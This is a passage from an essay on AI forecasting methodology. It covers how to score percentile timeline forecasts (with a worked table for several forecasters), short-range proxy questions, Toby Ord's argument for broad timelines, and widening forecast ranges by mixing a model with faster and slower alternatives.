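The old forecasts were hard to score because they consisted of a date and nothing else. Modern timelines usually come with percentiles, and these can be scored with a standard rule. If a is the percentile (0.1 for the 10th), q the date the forecaster gave for it and x the date on which the milestone arrives, the penalty is

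a × (x − q) if the milestone arrives after q, and

(1 − a) × (q − x) if it arrives before.

For a 10th-percentile forecast, the penalty for each month the technology arrives before the forecast date is nine times the penalty for each month it arrives after. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should therefore name the date by which they think the technology has a 10% chance of arriving.

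The table applies the rule to the August 2026 forecasts for AC, assuming AC arrives in January 2029. The last column measures waiting times from August 2026 on a natural log scale, so an error of a factor of two counts the same however long the wait.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Total, months | Total, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2.4 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 0.55 |
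| Halstead | 2.4 | 0 | 25.2 | 27.6 | 0.40 |
| Lifland | 1.9 | 6.0 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 0.57 |

Halstead's median is exactly right, but he scores much worse than Kokotajlo when time is measured in months, because his 90th percentile is in 2050. On the log scale, Halstead scores best, and Lifland scores almost as well as Kokotajlo. The log scale seems fairer for timelines if errors grow in proportion to the horizon, as Mullins's results suggest. People should choose the scale before they know the outcome.

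Forecasters' probabilities of arrival by fixed dates can also be graded with the Brier score, and this can begin before the milestone arrives. If 2027 ends without AC, everyone's probability of AC by that date can be scored immediately.

A single arrival date is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If an overconfident forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, a milestone landing inside the range is just 1.6 times as likely for a well-calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one. Ten unrelated milestones would be stronger evidence. If only five landed inside their ranges, that result would be about nine times as likely for the overconfident forecaster. But AI milestones are related, and one wrong growth rate can push ten of them outside their ranges together.

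### Short questions as stand-ins

Forecasts over decades take decades to score, so forecasters often rely on questions that resolve within a year. Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy essay includes unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project that give some support to this practice. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at predicting its outcome. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

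The forecasters' accuracy fell slowly over eight months and might also fall slowly over several years, but the results stop at about a year. Tetlock's long-range results are a more useful guide to choosing whom to ask. Where specialists can't forecast better than generalists over a short period, they are unlikely to do so over a long one.

Short-term questions are worst at revealing the errors that matter most to a timeline. The present level of a trend matters more than its growth rate in a one-year forecast, but the growth rate dominates over ten years, as Farmer and Lafond's formula implies. A forecaster with a slightly wrong rate can therefore do well on yearly questions for a long time. Questions about next year's benchmark scores also don't test whether the forecaster has chosen the right threshold for the milestone.

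A better stand-in is a short-term question on which rival timelines disagree. If one forecaster thinks AI will soon handle messy office work and another thinks this will take decades, a test of such work next year is more informative than another mathematics benchmark. Asking the same question about several successive years also shows whether the errors are growing in one direction.

### The case for broad timelines

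In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that nearly everyone should give AI a wide range of arrival dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree have better judgment. Ord adds that most well-informed people have wide ranges themselves, including those known for predicting a single year.

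In March 2026, Ord gave his own median as 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. His milestone was AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This milestone is later and vaguer than AC. A commenter on *Broad timelines* objected that Ord's examples of transformative change, such as permanent unemployment for half of all people, could happen at quite different times. Ord agreed but thought a sharper milestone would be less relevant to people's plans.

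A wide range of possible arrival dates changes which plans are sensible. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave AI as good as top experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord also considered whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

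Another commenter accepted the wide range but drew the opposite lesson, that most people should concentrate on the early scenarios because they are more dangerous and today's work will have more influence on them. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that deferring to other experts barely changed these estimates.

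The stronger objection to Ord is that evidence should sometimes narrow a range. Kokotajlo narrowed his slightly in August because three methods of dating AC agreed. Disagreement among experts alone also doesn't determine how wide a forecast should be, since some of them may have better track records or newer information. Ord wrote eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

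The three methods behind Kokotajlo's narrower range used the same projection of AI progress. Their agreement makes an arithmetic mistake or an odd choice of input less likely, but it gives almost no evidence about how likely progress is to depart from that projection.

### Widening a range for model error

A forecaster can allow for that chance by mixing the model's forecast with forecasts based on different assumptions. For example, a model might put a milestone four years away, with an 80% range of two to eight years. The forecaster might give this model 60% of the weight and give 25% to a slower alternative in which benchmark progress doesn't carry over to real work (median 15 years, range 5 to 45). The other 15% would go to a faster alternative in which AI speeds up its own development (median two years, range one to four).

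If M(t), S(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of arrival within t years under the model, the slower alternative and the faster one, the mixed forecast is

F(t) = 0.60 × M(t) + 0.25 × S(t) + 0.15 × Q(t).

The model gives a 90% chance of arrival within eight years, the slower alternative 23% and the faster one more than 99%, so the mixture's probability, F, is about 75%. Moving from the model alone to the mixture raises the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 25% and the chance of arrival within two years from 10% to 14%. The model's 80% range, two to eight years, therefore has only a 61% chance of containing the arrival date.

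The new percentiles are the times at which F reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. These figures are based on the assumption that the logarithm of each waiting time follows a bell curve.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Mixture | 1.7 years | 4.4 years | 19 years |

The median hardly moves, but the 90th percentile more than doubles. Averaging the three sets of percentiles instead would give a 90th percentile of about 17 years and would hide that most of the late probability comes from one alternative.

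If agreement between methods persuaded the forecaster to narrow the model's own range to between 2.5 and 6.4 years, the 90th percentile of the mixture would stay at nearly 19 years. If it instead persuaded them to lower the weight on the slower alternative from 25% to 10% and give the difference to the model, the 90th percentile would fall to about ten years. So the forecaster has to ask whether the agreement is evidence against the slower alternative. A direct test on real work could provide that evidence, but agreement among three methods can't if they all assume that benchmark progress carries over to real work.

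The weights are a matter of judgement, and past records suggest only that they shouldn't be tiny. Each alternative should have a stated reason, so that later evidence can count for or against it. The forecaster also has to check what the model already contains. If benchmark progress fails to carry over in some of its simulations, adding the full 25% would count that possibility twice.

If two years pass without the milestone, the weight on the faster alternative falls from 15% to 9%, because under it, the milestone had an even chance of arriving by then. The weight on the slower alternative rises from 25% to 29%, and the weight on the model rises from 60% to 63%. The median arrival date moves about eight months later, even if every measurement in those two years exactly matched the model's prediction.
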